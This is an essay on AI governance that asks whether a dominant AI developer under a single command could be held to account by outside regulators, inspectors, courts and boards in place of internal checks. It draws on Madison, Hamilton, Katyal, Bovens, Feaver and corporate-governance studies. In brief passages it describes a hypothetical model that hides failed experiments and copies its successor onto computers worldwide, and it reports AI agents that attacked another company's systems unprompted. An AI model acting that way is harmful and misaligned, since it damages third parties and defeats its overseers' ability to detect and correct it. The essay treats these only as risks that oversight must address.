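# Outside oversight in place of internal checks in a dominant AI developer

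## The question and its terms

Writers on AI governance disagree about how many organisations should build the most powerful AI systems. Some argue that these systems would arrive more safely if a single developer were well ahead of the rest, because it would have time to stop and test them. But whoever ran that developer would hold a great deal of power, and few people could refuse them. One proposed remedy is to leave the developer under a single command and have outside regulators, inspectors, courts and boards check it. It is an open question whether outsiders could do this without rival centres of power inside the developer.

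### The case for a single leader

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) gives a good short summary of the case for merging Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas), though Forethought ended up doubting that case. Competing projects hurry because each fears that another will arrive first, and hurrying reduces safety work. It also makes it harder to pause when AI passes from human level to far beyond it, which is when Forethought thinks safety work is worth most. A merged project would have no Western rivals, and so much less reason to hurry. It would also give thieves fewer security systems to break into, and would have more money to defend them.

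Forethought's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good. Its main concern was that a single project would concentrate power. It also argued that regulation might slow a race among several companies without a merger, and that China might respond to a merger by speeding up.

Arguments of this kind tend to treat the leader as one agent with one will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", and thought its chief attraction was that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent agencies could not. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, state in their entry on the term that humanity has to "behave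 roughly like a coherent agent". A singleton is far larger than an AI company, but the reasoning carries over to the leading developer, which is assumed to slow down once it decides to.

Forethought pointed out that teams inside a single project might race one another. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic"; a democratic world republic would count as one. So anyone who wants the benefits of a single leader still has to explain how to govern it from within.

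If several groups inside the leader could hold up its decisions, this could slow it down, leak its secrets or split it. The best-known statement of the first two worries is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris, two brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States might run a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They concluded that checks and balances take time to develop and slow progress, and that the project must closely guard information about its major decisions to prevent damaging leaks. These are informed judgements, and nobody has measured the effects. The worry about a split has less support. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom remarked that conspirators in a position to seize power must fear a smaller coalition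 of insiders as well as infiltration from outside, but a company with settled rules about who outranks whom is a different case.

A simpler problem with undivided control is that nobody can stop a bad decision. Bostrom observed that when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may leave. A bad singleton faces none of this. Harris and Harris thought the problem would get worse as AI agents took over research, since a handful of people, or even one, might then control a laboratory's most advanced work. They also thought that nobody could undo too much concentration of control afterward.

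Some proposals therefore try to keep a single command inside the developer and place the checks on it outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he predicted and defended a project led by the US government. He argued that neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should hold the equivalent of the nuclear button, whereas the laws, courts and constitutional checks that restrain the American government have lasted for hundreds of years. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress.

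Neither author relies on outsiders alone. Aschenbrenner's list of checks includes the general who refuses an illegal order, and that general is inside the chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted internal auditors and a protected channel through which technical staff could dissent. The strict version of the idea, in which outside checks replace inside ones, goes further than either author does. It is worth testing because it is the only version that could keep all the speed and secrecy of a single command.

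### Dominance and command

A *dominant AI actor* is a developer so far ahead of its rivals that competition no longer restrains it. The size of the lead matters less than its effect. A leading developer is not dominant if customers can move to a product that is nearly as good, or if a rival has the skill and motive to expose the developer's failings.

No company fits this definition in late 2026. Several developers compete at the frontier, so evidence from today's companies, including what outside evaluators have learned while working inside them, concerns leading firms rather than a dominant one. Applying it to a dominant firm probably makes the case for oversight look stronger than it is. A leading firm may admit inspectors partly because a rival has done so or because its customers care, and a dominant firm would feel less pressure from either. The evidence could also understate the case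 in one respect, because a firm with no close rival has less reason to fear that an inspector will carry its secrets to a competitor and has more time to answer questions.

*Unified command* means that one person or small group makes the final decisions and the organisation carries them out. The leaders may consult widely, but nobody inside can stop them. *Internal pluralism* means that several centres inside an organisation can disagree with, delay or block its leadership. A safety team whose consent the company needs before it releases a model is one such centre. A safety team that can only write memos provides much less pluralism, because its disagreement can't delay anything. Hastings-Woodhouse recognised this difference when she specified that her dissent channel should resolve complaints as well as receive them.

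### External accountability

"Accountability" is often used loosely, and a precise definition matters here. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these conditions must be met, so a speech to the general public does not qualify, and neither does an account that the speaker was free to withhold.

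The consequences need only be possible. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having one's reputation ruined on television. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste without having the power to end it, and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. Bovens called this indirect arrangement "diagonal" accountability, and it covers much of what inspectors do.

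*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A developer whose leaders are candid and conscientious has the virtue, but it can lose it when the leaders change or change their minds. The proposal to check a single command from outside depends on the mechanism. The 2007 definition allows the forum to be the actor's own superior, so the proposal adds the condition that, for *external accountability*, the forum must be outside the organisation.

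Four arrangements resemble external accountability closely enough to pass for it.

**Publishing information.** A developer that publishes a report on the tests of its new model informs the public, but this gives no particular body the right to ask follow-up questions. Bovens treated transparency as necessary for accountability, because a forum needs information, but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. Publication can still create pressure. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. He left open whether such cases amount to full accountability, since the possibility of judgement and sanction is often missing.

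**Market competition.** Customers who leave impose a real consequence on a company, and for many companies it is the most painful one. But the company owes those customers no justification, and they have no forum in which to question it. Competition therefore restrains a company without holding it to account, and dominance removes the restraint. Forethought considered whether rules could replace competition inside a single project, such as a requirement to let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. It judged such rules less robust than real rivals, because the project would follow them as a matter of policy rather than survival and could more easily go back on them. External accountability may have the same weakness, because once the market no longer supplies the consequence, law or a charter has to supply it and somebody has to enforce it.

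A developer might convene a council of eminent scientists and listen to its advice. Bovens classed such consultation as an input to policy, which lacks the justification, judgement and consequences that accountability involves. The council moves towards accountability if the developer has to answer its objections, and further if a legislature is ready to act on its complaints. It would then resemble an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress.

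**Sharing in the decision.** This is the hardest case because Bovens's account supports two answers. He described accountability as retrospective, with actors answering after the fact, and kept it separate from policy making. Yet he also listed the veto among the possible consequences, which means a forum may block or amend what the actor has decided. The most workable distinction is between judging a decision and making it. An outsider acts as a forum if the developer's leaders settle on a plan and must justify it to the outsider, who can refuse it, but an outsider who sits with the leaders and votes on what the plan should be has joined the command.

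The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed shows how little can separate outside oversight from internal checks. It would approve or reject key decisions, particularly the training of new models and the granting of wider permissions to AI systems, which sounds like a forum with a veto. But she also counts the board as part of the project's leadership. On that reading, it is one of the centres of an internally plural project, even if its members have jobs elsewhere.

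The distinction matters in practice because an outsider who shares in decisions brings back the delays and wider sharing of secrets that unified command was meant to avoid, and then has to judge conduct it helped choose. Prior approval, a rule that the developer may not take a step until an overseer agrees, is a borderline case. It counts as accountability so long as the developer decides what to propose and the overseer can only accept, refuse or demand a better justification, but it still causes delay.

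When one person makes the decisions, an outside forum knows whom to summon. In large organisations, so many people usually contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it, which Bovens called "the problem of many hands". The disadvantage of unified command is that the rank and file do not appear before the forum, so it may hear only the account of the person at the top.

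### The overseers, and an older form of the question

An *overseer* is an outside body that the developer answers to, and four kinds matter most. A regulator is a public authority that applies rules to the developer and can penalise it for breaking them. An inspector examines the developer's records, systems and staff and reports the findings, often to another body that can act on them. A court decides whether the developer has broken the law when someone brings a case. An outside board is made up of people who do not work for the developer, and the developer's leaders must justify certain decisions to it.

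Bovens judged arrangements like these by whether they give voters and their representatives control, prevent abuses of power, and help officials learn from mistakes. The second standard matters most for a dominant developer. Meeting it depends on whether the forum has enough investigative power to uncover abuse and strong enough sanctions to deter it. Bovens traced this concern to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, one of whom posed nearly the same choice between inside and outside checks.

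In *Federalist, no. 51*, published in February 1788 during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, Madison wrote that if angels governed men, "neither external nor internal controuls" on government would be necessary. Since they do not, he wanted both. He considered dependence on the people the primary control, but wrote that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", by which he meant dividing power within the government to set ambition against ambition. He began the essay by arguing that "exterior provisions" had proved inadequate to keep the departments of government apart, so its interior structure had to make up the defect.

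On a plain reading, Madison's argument counts against replacing internal checks with external ones. But his case concerns a national government, which has no stronger domestic authority above it, whereas a company operates under a state that can fine it, search it or close it. That difference is a fair reason to reopen his conclusion for companies, but only while the state remains the stronger party.

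Madison's conditions for a working check apply to outside bodies as well as internal ones. He wrote that each department should have "a will of its own", with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and as little dependence as possible on them for pay. A board whose members the chief executive picks fails that test, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees risks failing it. Madison also distrusted any power so independent that it answers to nobody. He called hereditary or self-appointed rulers who protect a minority from a majority "a precarious security", because they might turn against both. The same concern would apply to an overseer strong enough to command a dominant AI developer.

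## What internal checks do, and which of their tasks an outsider could take over

People inside an organisation check its leaders in four main ways. They raise contrary facts before the leaders decide, refuse to carry out orders, prevent one person from seizing control, and correct errors afterwards. An outsider may be able to do only some of these tasks.

A hypothetical decision helps to test each task. A developer has trained, but not released, a model that is better at AI research than any earlier one. The chief executive wants it to write most of the code and design most of the experiments for its successor, which would save months. But the successor could inherit any fault that testers missed, such as a habit of hiding failed experiments, and staff would understand the successor less well because they had done less of the work. Rules that apply only on release would not cover this internal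 use.

### The tasks of insiders

Bringing contrary facts is the task that a unified command can most easily tolerate, because its leaders remain free to ignore them. *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), by the law professor Neal Katyal, describes in detail how this works in the American government. Katyal wanted government departments to have overlapping responsibilities, so that each would have to persuade the others. He argued that, as in a market, a president is better served by several competing suppliers of information than by one. His main example came from the political scientist Richard Neustadt. Franklin Roosevelt gave his officials overlapping jobs and kept his own contacts in the agencies, and aides who had spent days investigating something would find that he already knew about it. Eisenhower preferred an orderly flow of paper and, in Neustadt's view, was typically the last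 person in his office to learn the details.

In the invented case, the contrary fact might be that an engineer saw the model delete the record of a failed test. An embedded evaluator is a member of an independent organisation who works inside the company with continuing access to its systems, records or staff. Such an evaluator could run separate tests and show the chief executive the results, and might speak more freely than the engineer because the chief executive does not decide the evaluator's pay or promotion. But an evaluator mostly tests for faults that somebody has already thought of. The engineer came across the deleted record by accident, and the evaluator will hear of it only if the engineer mentions it.

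Internal checks also work only if the leader asks for advice, or at least listens to it. Katyal conceded that overlapping departments had failed to restrain the American "war on terror". The White House cut departments out of decisions, and kept the final details of its plan for military trials even from the national security adviser and the secretary of state. When it did consult departments, political pressure weakened their advice. The Office of Legal Counsel, which was supposed to settle legal disagreements within the executive, had lost its independence. A developer's chief executive could leave out an embedded evaluator just as easily. Katyal proposed a statute requiring consultation before action where time allowed. A similar law could require a developer to consult outsiders before using a model to develop its successor, though the developer would not have to take their advice.

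Katyal also admired the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats send their disagreements to the department's leaders. Secretary of State William Rogers created it in 1971 because he thought he was not hearing contrary views. In most cases the department must acknowledge a dissent within two days and give a full reply within two months. Katyal's evidence that the channel works is weak. Secretaries of state have praised it, and all 22 mid-level officers who won an award for dissent between 1968 and 1992 later rose into the senior ranks. But officers able enough to win an award might have risen anyway, and their careers are little evidence of what happened to dissenters who won nothing. If an AI developer used the same two-month deadline, its chief executive could finish much of the work on a successor model before a reply was due.

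Refusal is much harder for an outsider to take over. If the successor project needs twenty engineers to set it up and most of them decline, the project stops, at least until the chief executive finds others. The engineers do not need proof that the model is faulty, because they can refuse on a strong suspicion. A regulator receives no orders to refuse. It can withhold a licence, and a supplier can withhold computing capacity, but either would have to know what the developer intended to do with it, and a regulator would normally need legal grounds as well. A unified command also exists to prevent staff from refusing, and their refusal will lose much of its force if AI systems take over the engineers' work.

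An outsider can do more about seizure of the organisation, mostly by writing rules in advance. Katyal's example is the National Security Act of 1947, in which Congress kept the American military in four separate services so that no president could abolish one of them. A legislature could likewise require several people to consent before anyone changes the instructions of a developer's most capable model. This would matter in the invented case, where someone with sole control of the model could tell it to build a successor that secretly served that person. But requiring several people to consent is a form of internal pluralism, even if an outsider wrote the rule. If the outsider instead held one of the necessary passwords, it would share in the command it was meant to judge. An outside board could stay more separate by dismissing the chief executive afterwards, if the chief executive still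 needs the board's recognition by then.

Outsiders are best suited to correcting errors afterwards. Insiders who made a decision have reasons to defend it that a court or an auditor lacks. Katyal accepted that presidents must sometimes act fast, but he wanted other agencies to review their actions after the emergency. An outside inspector could do the same for a developer by reading the records of how the model built its successor and ordering the company to discard the successor if the model had cheated.

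This helps only if the error can be reversed and someone discovers it. Reversal becomes less likely if the successor has already begun work on a third model. Discovery is also uncertain, because a court decides only the cases people bring to it, and nobody outside the company has yet suffered harm that would lead them to sue. *White House Inspection* (2026), a law review article about investigating misconduct at the top of the American government, makes the general point that a law has force only if someone can enforce it, which requires knowing about violations.

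### People whom insiders do not represent

Unlike insiders, outsiders can also speak with authority for people who have no place in the organisation. A developer's engineers may worry a great deal about the public, but their pay and reputations depend on the company, and no member of the public chose them. If the faulty successor later harms hospital patients or puts a town's largest employer out of business, the people affected will have had no say in the decision to build it.

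An overseer outside the organisation will not necessarily speak for these people. Katyal observed that decisions in the war on terror routinely affected people who could not vote, such as detainees, and he counted this among the reasons why public accountability was weak and internal checks were needed. An elected legislature has little incentive to defend people outside its electorate. A developer in one country could affect people everywhere, and most of them, like the detainees, would have no vote in that country. An overseer speaks for a group only if it has an obligation to the group, for example because the group elects it or has the right to bring complaints that it must hear.

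### Substitutes and complements

Several of these tasks seem to need both an insider to notice a problem and an outsider who can do something about it. In economic terms, two checks are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if having one makes the other more valuable.

To make this exact, let V be the probability that the checks in place stop a bad decision. The checks are substitutes if

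V(both) − V(insiders only) < V(outsiders only) − V(neither)

because outsiders then add less when insiders are present than when they are absent. If the left side is larger, the checks are complements. If the two sides are equal, the value of one check does not depend on the other.

Suppose insiders can stop a bad decision by themselves and do so with probability 0.6, and outsiders can also stop it by themselves, independently, with probability 0.5. Both groups miss the decision with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so at least one of them stops it with probability 0.8. The checks are substitutes, because adding outsiders raises the probability by only 0.2 when insiders are already in place, but by 0.5 when there is no other check.

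Now suppose that insiders notice and report a bad decision with probability 0.6 but have no power to stop it. Outsiders can stop half of the decisions that insiders report to them, and have no other source of information. Together they stop a bad decision with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Neither group can stop any bad decisions without the other, so the two checks are complements.

| Who is checking | Each group can find and stop a bad decision alone | Insiders report, outsiders act |
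|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Insiders only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Outsiders only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Calling two checks substitutes can mislead, because replacing one with the other may still reduce protection. When insiders and outsiders can each act alone, a developer that removes its internal checks still cuts the share of bad decisions stopped from 80% to 50%. To make up the difference, the outsiders would have to stop 80% by themselves.

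The figure of 0.8 also depends on how much overlap there is between what the two groups miss. If outsiders catch only what insiders would have caught, the two groups together still stop only 0.6. If outsiders catch everything that insiders miss, the total is 1. An oversight body staffed by former employees of the developer would probably bring the total closer to 0.6, since its members learned to look for the same faults as the insiders.

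Two checks can be complements only if one makes the other work better, as when an engineer's tip helps an inspector find the right record. Otherwise, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So whether outsiders can replace insiders depends largely on how much outsiders can find without being told where to look.

A mixed case is probably more realistic than either column of the table. Suppose outsiders still stop half of the decisions that insiders report, and also stop 0.2 of the unreported ones through their own inspections. With insiders present, outsiders stop 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 of all the decisions. Without insiders, they stop only 0.2, so the developer loses nearly half of its protection even though the outsiders are as competent and powerful as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of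 the real ones for AI companies.

### The argument among American lawyers

Legal scholars have argued about the reverse question, whether internal checks can replace external ones that have failed. Katyal thought the external checks on American presidents had collapsed in matters of war. In his account, Congress passes a vaguely worded law, the president interprets it as a grant of wide powers, and the courts, which tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs, accept the interpretation. Congress can reverse it only with a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a large majority in both houses. Members of Congress foresee this and do not try. When the president's party controls Congress, party loyalty gives them another reason not to challenge the president.

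Katyal called internal checks a "second-best" solution. Besides overlapping departments and required consultation, he proposed stronger career protection for civil servants, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. He would have let the president override these checks because he believed the consequences of doing so openly would deter most abuses.

In *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency* (2006), the political scientist William Howell replied that Katyal had overstated both the problem and the value of his solution. Howell pointed out that a silent Congress may simply agree with the president. Without an independent measure of what Congress wants, observers can't tell agreement from surrender. An AI developer's overseer that never objects would be equally hard to interpret. It might be satisfied, or it might be captured, meaning that it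 serves the interests of the developer it is supposed to check.

Howell also thought that outsiders could restrain a president without passing laws. Hearings, investigations and public criticism give a president more to lose by acting alone, and he listed several disputes in which the Bush administration took an extreme position and then retreated, including one over the sale of port operations to a company from Dubai. He and Jon Pevehouse had studied half a century of American foreign policy and found that presidents who faced strong and unified opponents in Congress used military force less often and took longer to begin. He thought much less of internal checks, because presidents fill agencies with people who think as they do and move important decisions into their own office. He called these checks "likely fifth-best options", behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international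 organisations.

Howell's argument, if right, supports checking a single command from outside. Chief executives choose their senior staff much as presidents do, so an internal safety team could come to share the views of the person it is supposed to restrain. But Howell took his examples from public debates, in which the president's opponents knew what the president wanted to do. Outsiders would not know that a developer had set an unreleased model to work on its successor unless the company or someone in it told them. Howell also found that Congress restrained presidents' use of military force mainly when their opponents were strong there. So an outside check of this kind depends on who holds the outside office, and a developer's allies may hold it for years.

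In *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (2009), Gillian Metzger took a position between these two, describing internal constraints and external checks on the executive as mutually reinforcing, which makes them complements in economic terms. She also observed that the courts' separation-of-powers doctrine generally fails to connect them.

Katyal's own proposals support Metzger's description. His civil servants depend on Congress to protect their careers, and Congress depends on their reports to find out what the executive is doing. Howell objected that Katyal's reforms relied on the same Congress he accused of giving up. Katyal had expected this objection and answered that Congress finds it easier to redesign institutions than to pass specific policies, because interest groups cannot easily tell who will lose from a redesign. His evidence was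 that Congress reorganised much of the executive in the Homeland Security Act of 2002 while neglecting the legal conduct of the war on terror. This is a fair answer about how a legislature can create a check, but it does not explain who will defend the check later.

The inspectors general, watchdogs who work inside American federal agencies and investigate them, show why that matters. President Trump dismissed some 18 of them, according to the New York Sun's *Trump Fires the Inspectors General*, an editorial unsympathetic to his critics. Senator Schiff argued that the dismissals were illegal, partly because the president had not given Congress 30 days' notice. A notice rule gives an outside body time to defend an inside one, but it achieves little if the outside body does not insist on it. Developers' internal safety teams would be in a similar position if their only protection were a promise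 in a company charter.

Other lawyers have also treated the two kinds of check as parts of one system. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, Michaels (2015) argued that American administrative government acquired its own checks and balances in the 1930s and 1940s, with power divided among politically appointed agency heads, an independent civil service, and a varied civil society outside government. In *Executive Self-Controls*, Raven-Hansen returned to Madison's remark about angels and concluded that both kinds of control are necessary, although lawyers usually study only the external kind. Both argued from constitutional history and design, and neither measured how much protection a government loses when it gives up one kind of check.

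### Evidence from companies

Economists have tried to measure something close to this in companies. Cremers and Nair (2005), in *Governance Mechanisms and Equity Prices*, compared an external check, the threat of a takeover, with what they called an internal one, the presence of a large shareholder. In a takeover, an outside buyer gains control of a company and can replace its managers. A large shareholder has enough money at stake to watch the managers closely. This differs from internal pluralism, because a large shareholder such as a pension fund does not work at the company and cannot refuse the chief executive's orders.

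Cremers and Nair (2003), in a draft of the same paper, followed about 1,500 firms a year from September 1990 to December 2001. They measured each firm's exposure to takeover by counting how many of 24 defensive provisions protected it. They measured shareholder oversight in two ways: the stake of the largest institutional investor that owned more than 5% of the firm, and the combined stake of 18 large public pension funds. They sorted the firms into four groups by exposure to takeover and divided each group into four by the size of the shareholding, which gave 16 portfolios. For each portfolio they calculated the abnormal return, which is the return left after allowing for market movements and the usual effects of company size, book value relative to market price, and recent price trends.

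Among firms with the largest institutional stakes, those most exposed to takeovers earned 10.8% a year more in abnormal returns than those least exposed. The gap was 9.5% when ownership was measured by pension fund stakes. Cremers and Nair found no significant gap at lower levels of ownership. Large institutional stakes went with a 7.9% higher abnormal return only among firms exposed to takeovers. The pattern for pension funds was similar but not statistically significant. These figures give large firms more weight. When they weighted all firms equally, exposure to takeovers also mattered at the second-highest level of ownership, so one check depended strongly, but not entirely, on the other.

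Shleifer and Vishny's 1986 theory offers an explanation. Large shareholders gain when a takeover raises the value of their shares, so they have a reason to help a bidder. If no large shareholder will help, a company may attract no bid even if it has no takeover defences. An outside inspector may likewise need someone closer to the developer who wants the inspection to succeed.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Cremers and Nair did not claim that the checks caused the returns. They also found that firms with both checks had a lower market value relative to their assets than firms with only one, and they thought some of the extra return might be a reward for risk. Shareholder returns are a poor measure of whether a company avoids harming other people. The complementary effect was also stronger in small firms, perhaps because large firms cost more to buy. A dominant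 AI developer would be among the most expensive companies in the world, so the threat of a takeover would have little effect on it.

Earlier studies of when companies replaced their top managers disagree. As Cremers and Nair report, Hadlock and Lumer (1997) and Mikkelson and Partch (1997) concluded that internal monitoring depends on outside pressure, while Denis and Kruse (2000) and Huson, Parrino and Starks (2001) concluded that it works equally well without that pressure. Cremers and Nair classed the second conclusion as evidence that the two checks are substitutes. On the stricter definition, it shows only that neither check alters the value of the other, so a company that dropped one would lose everything that check contributed. Cremers and Nair also thought that counting dismissals was misleading, because a threat that works on a manager never ends in a dismissal.

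The clearest sign that companies substitute one check for another comes from Gillan, Hartzell and Starks (2003), who found that companies less exposed to takeovers had more independent boards. Companies may strengthen one check to make up for the weakness of another, as a theory Pound proposed in 1992 predicts. Cremers and Nair objected that this shows which checks companies have, but not whether a company with one strong check performs as well as a company with two. The economist Michael Jensen came nearest to supporting outside checks alone. In 1993 he argued that internal controls had failed in American companies during the 1970s and 1980s and that the threat of takeover was the main discipline on managers.

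## The argument for one command that answers to outsiders

The proposal to leave a dominant developer under one command, and to check it only from outside, rests on six premises:

1. A unified command decides faster and more consistently than an organisation with several centres of power.
2. It makes responsibility traceable, because outsiders know who made each decision.
3. Outsiders can learn enough about the developer's conduct to judge it.
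4. They can act in time to prevent harm or undo it.
5. They can compel the developer to obey.
6. They can do all this without becoming the new ruler.

Premises 1 and 2 are the reasons for wanting a unified command, and either might be enough on its own. Premises 3 to 6 are the reasons for thinking the arrangement is safe, and the case fails if any one of them is false. For example, an overseer that learns everything and can compel obedience does not make the arrangement safe if it always acts a month too late. Someone who is 80% sure of each of these four premises and treats them as independent should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

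An overseer that can force a dominant AI developer to obey can also demand its documents, so the power to compel helps outsiders learn about the developer. But that power also makes the overseer harder to restrain. The more certain it is that outsiders could force the developer to obey, the less certain it is that they would not end up ruling it.

### Speed and consistency

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic defence of a single executive in *The Federalist 70* (1788), a month after Madison's essay on divided power. He argued for one American president against people who wanted either two equal magistrates or a president who needed the consent of a council. He thought "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" came more easily to one person than to several, and that these qualities diminished as the number grew.

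Hamilton's explanation was mostly psychological. People often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, or because they dislike the people who did. Someone who was consulted and then overruled may feel bound in honour to make the plan fail. Hamilton accepted this drawback in a legislature, where haste does more harm than delay and disagreement encourages careful thought. Opposition there also has to stop once a law passes. Inside an executive, he argued, opponents can obstruct a plan from its first step to its last.

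He had little evidence for this. He wrote that the experience of other nations taught little on the subject, and he was astonished that Rome's two consuls had not quarrelled more often. He attributed their restraint to a shared class interest and to their habit of dividing the work, with one consul in the city and the other in the provinces. Then he turned from history to "reason and good sense". The closest he came to a test was his report that nearly all the intelligent men he had met from various states counted New York's single executive among the best features of its constitution.

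The American armed services offer a more recent comparison. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026) applies public choice theory, which assumes that officials pursue their own interests much as people do in markets, to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the service heads who advise the president. Each chief wants a larger budget for his own service, so the army's chief would recommend destroying a target with artillery and infantry even if a cruise missile would cost less. Civilian leaders are therefore unlikely to get the one correct plan they want. Rival teams inside an AI developer might give its chief executive similarly slanted advice.

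This is a prediction from theory, and it counts against pluralism less than it seems to. A president who hears only from the army may never learn that the cruise missile was cheaper. Katyal's point about competing suppliers of information suggests that rivalry makes advice less coherent but gives the leader a way to find out what each adviser has left out.

Premise 1 is more convincing about speed than about consistency. A single leader can stop a training run in an afternoon and start it again the next morning. The case for a dominant developer also needs the leader to keep to a decision to stop when it becomes expensive, and by definition nobody inside a unified command can enforce that. Subordinates also have their own purposes, so they may not all carry out an order in the same way.

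Hamilton's distinction between legislatures and executives also limits how much his argument helps an AI developer. If thieves are copying a model, or if AI agents are attacking another company's computers, one person should be able to shut the system down at once. But the decision to let a model design its successor affects a great many people, may be hard to reverse and can usually wait some weeks, which makes it more like passing a law than fighting a battle. Outsiders most want to check decisions of this sort, where speed is also least useful. A developer in a close race might answer that it cannot wait, but a dominant developer has no close rival.

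### Traceable responsibility

Hamilton thought that dividing the executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to censure or remove. A governor can always claim that his council overruled him or was too divided to agree on anything better, and few people will take the trouble to check.

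He cited New York, whose governor shared the power of appointment with a council. When some appointments were scandalous, the governor blamed the council, and its members blamed him for nominating the candidates. Likewise, an AI company's chief executive who needs a safety committee's consent might say that the committee approved a model, while the committee says that the chief executive's staff supplied the test results.

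Hamilton added that a small council may be more dangerous than one ruler, and he quoted with approval the remark that "the executive power is more easily confined when it is one". Six or twelve people can easily combine, and together they have more influence than any one of them. People also watch a single ruler more closely and suspect him sooner.

Hamilton's argument is the strongest support in the older literature for a unified command checked from outside, but it applies only where somebody can call the head of that command to account. He thought a council was wise in Britain because the law did not hold the king answerable for his conduct, and his councillors could at least answer to the nation for the advice they gave. In a republic, where the chief magistrate answers personally, he thought a council would only give the magistrate an excuse. If outsiders cannot compel a developer's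 chief executive to obey, the same reasoning supports having a council.

Being able to trace blame also has little value after an irreversible act. In the hypothetical case of a model that builds its own successor, suppose the successor copies itself onto computers all over the world. An inspector may know exactly who approved the project and when, but nobody can retrieve the copies.

Fear of blame might have prevented the decision if the leader knew it was wrong and expected to be punished for it. It works badly against honest mistakes, because a chief executive who sincerely believes that the successor is safe does not expect blame and may approve it. It also works badly if the leader expects success to put him out of reach of punishment. Hamilton's main remedy, removing an unfit person from office, comes too late in both cases.

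A committee can also make responsibility traceable, by recording its votes and having each member sign the reasons. Hamilton would have answered that members who collude can make a record as ambiguous as they like, and he was probably right that this makes an inquiry harder, but a single commander can keep bad records too.

The head of an AI company can now blame its models for what they do, as Hamilton's governor could blame his council. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. A law could make the head of an AI company answerable for whatever its models do, whether or not that head commands alone.

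Premise 2 therefore holds in a modest form. Having one decision-maker makes an inquiry easier and may discourage deliberate abuse, but it does little to prevent an honest mistake that can't be reversed.

### When a subordinate obeys

Being able to blame a leader restrains that leader only if they expect consequences. The political scientist Peter Feaver modelled this in *Armed Servants* (2003), a book about civilian control of the American military. According to *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, he started from the premise that civilians want a military strong enough to do anything they ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorise. Anyone overseeing a dominant AI developer would want much the same from it.

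Earlier theorists, above all Samuel Huntington, had relied on the professionalism of officers, meaning their voluntary submission to civilians. Feaver turned to principal–agent theory, which economists use to study how an employer (the principal) can get an employee (the agent) to do what the employer wants. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether Feaver's model suits Africa's new democracies, explains that civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military. The military then chooses whether to "work", which means pursuing what the civilians want, or to "shirk".

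In this argument, an army shirks when it pursues its own goals, even if it does so energetically. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, an article from the Ashbrook Center, points out that officers also shirk when they stall, or when they leak to the press to undermine a policy. Officers can also exaggerate a threat, or the cost of a mission they dislike. The essay on Africa compares them to a car mechanic who recommends the most expensive repair to a customer who doesn't understand engines. An AI developer might similarly exaggerate how close a foreign rival is when an overseer asks it to slow down.

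Civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring is expensive. The military's choice depends on whether it expects civilians to discover the shirking and to punish it. Feaver's main addition to the standard theory was to treat punishment as uncertain, where economists had usually assumed that it followed automatically. In a simplified form, the military works if

b < h + p × q × s

where b is what it gains by shirking, h is the value it places on the honour of obeying, p is the probability that civilians detect the shirking, q is the probability that they punish it once they have detected it, and s is what the punishment would cost the military.

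Suppose the military gains 10 from shirking, loses 40 if punished, and places no value on honour. If civilians detect half of all shirking and punish 60% of what they detect, the expected punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12, which is more than the military gains, so it obeys. If civilians instead detect all shirking but punish only 20% of it, the expected punishment falls to 1 × 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the military gains, so it shirks even though civilians will detect it.

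American presidents have differed a good deal in their willingness to punish insubordination. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared two clear cases. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his post. In Feaver's account, as the Ashbrook Center article reports it, the military obeyed during the Cold War even though its preferences differed widely from civilians', because close monitoring was fairly easy and officers thought punishment likely. Truman's firing of MacArthur, a popular war hero, did much to create that expectation.

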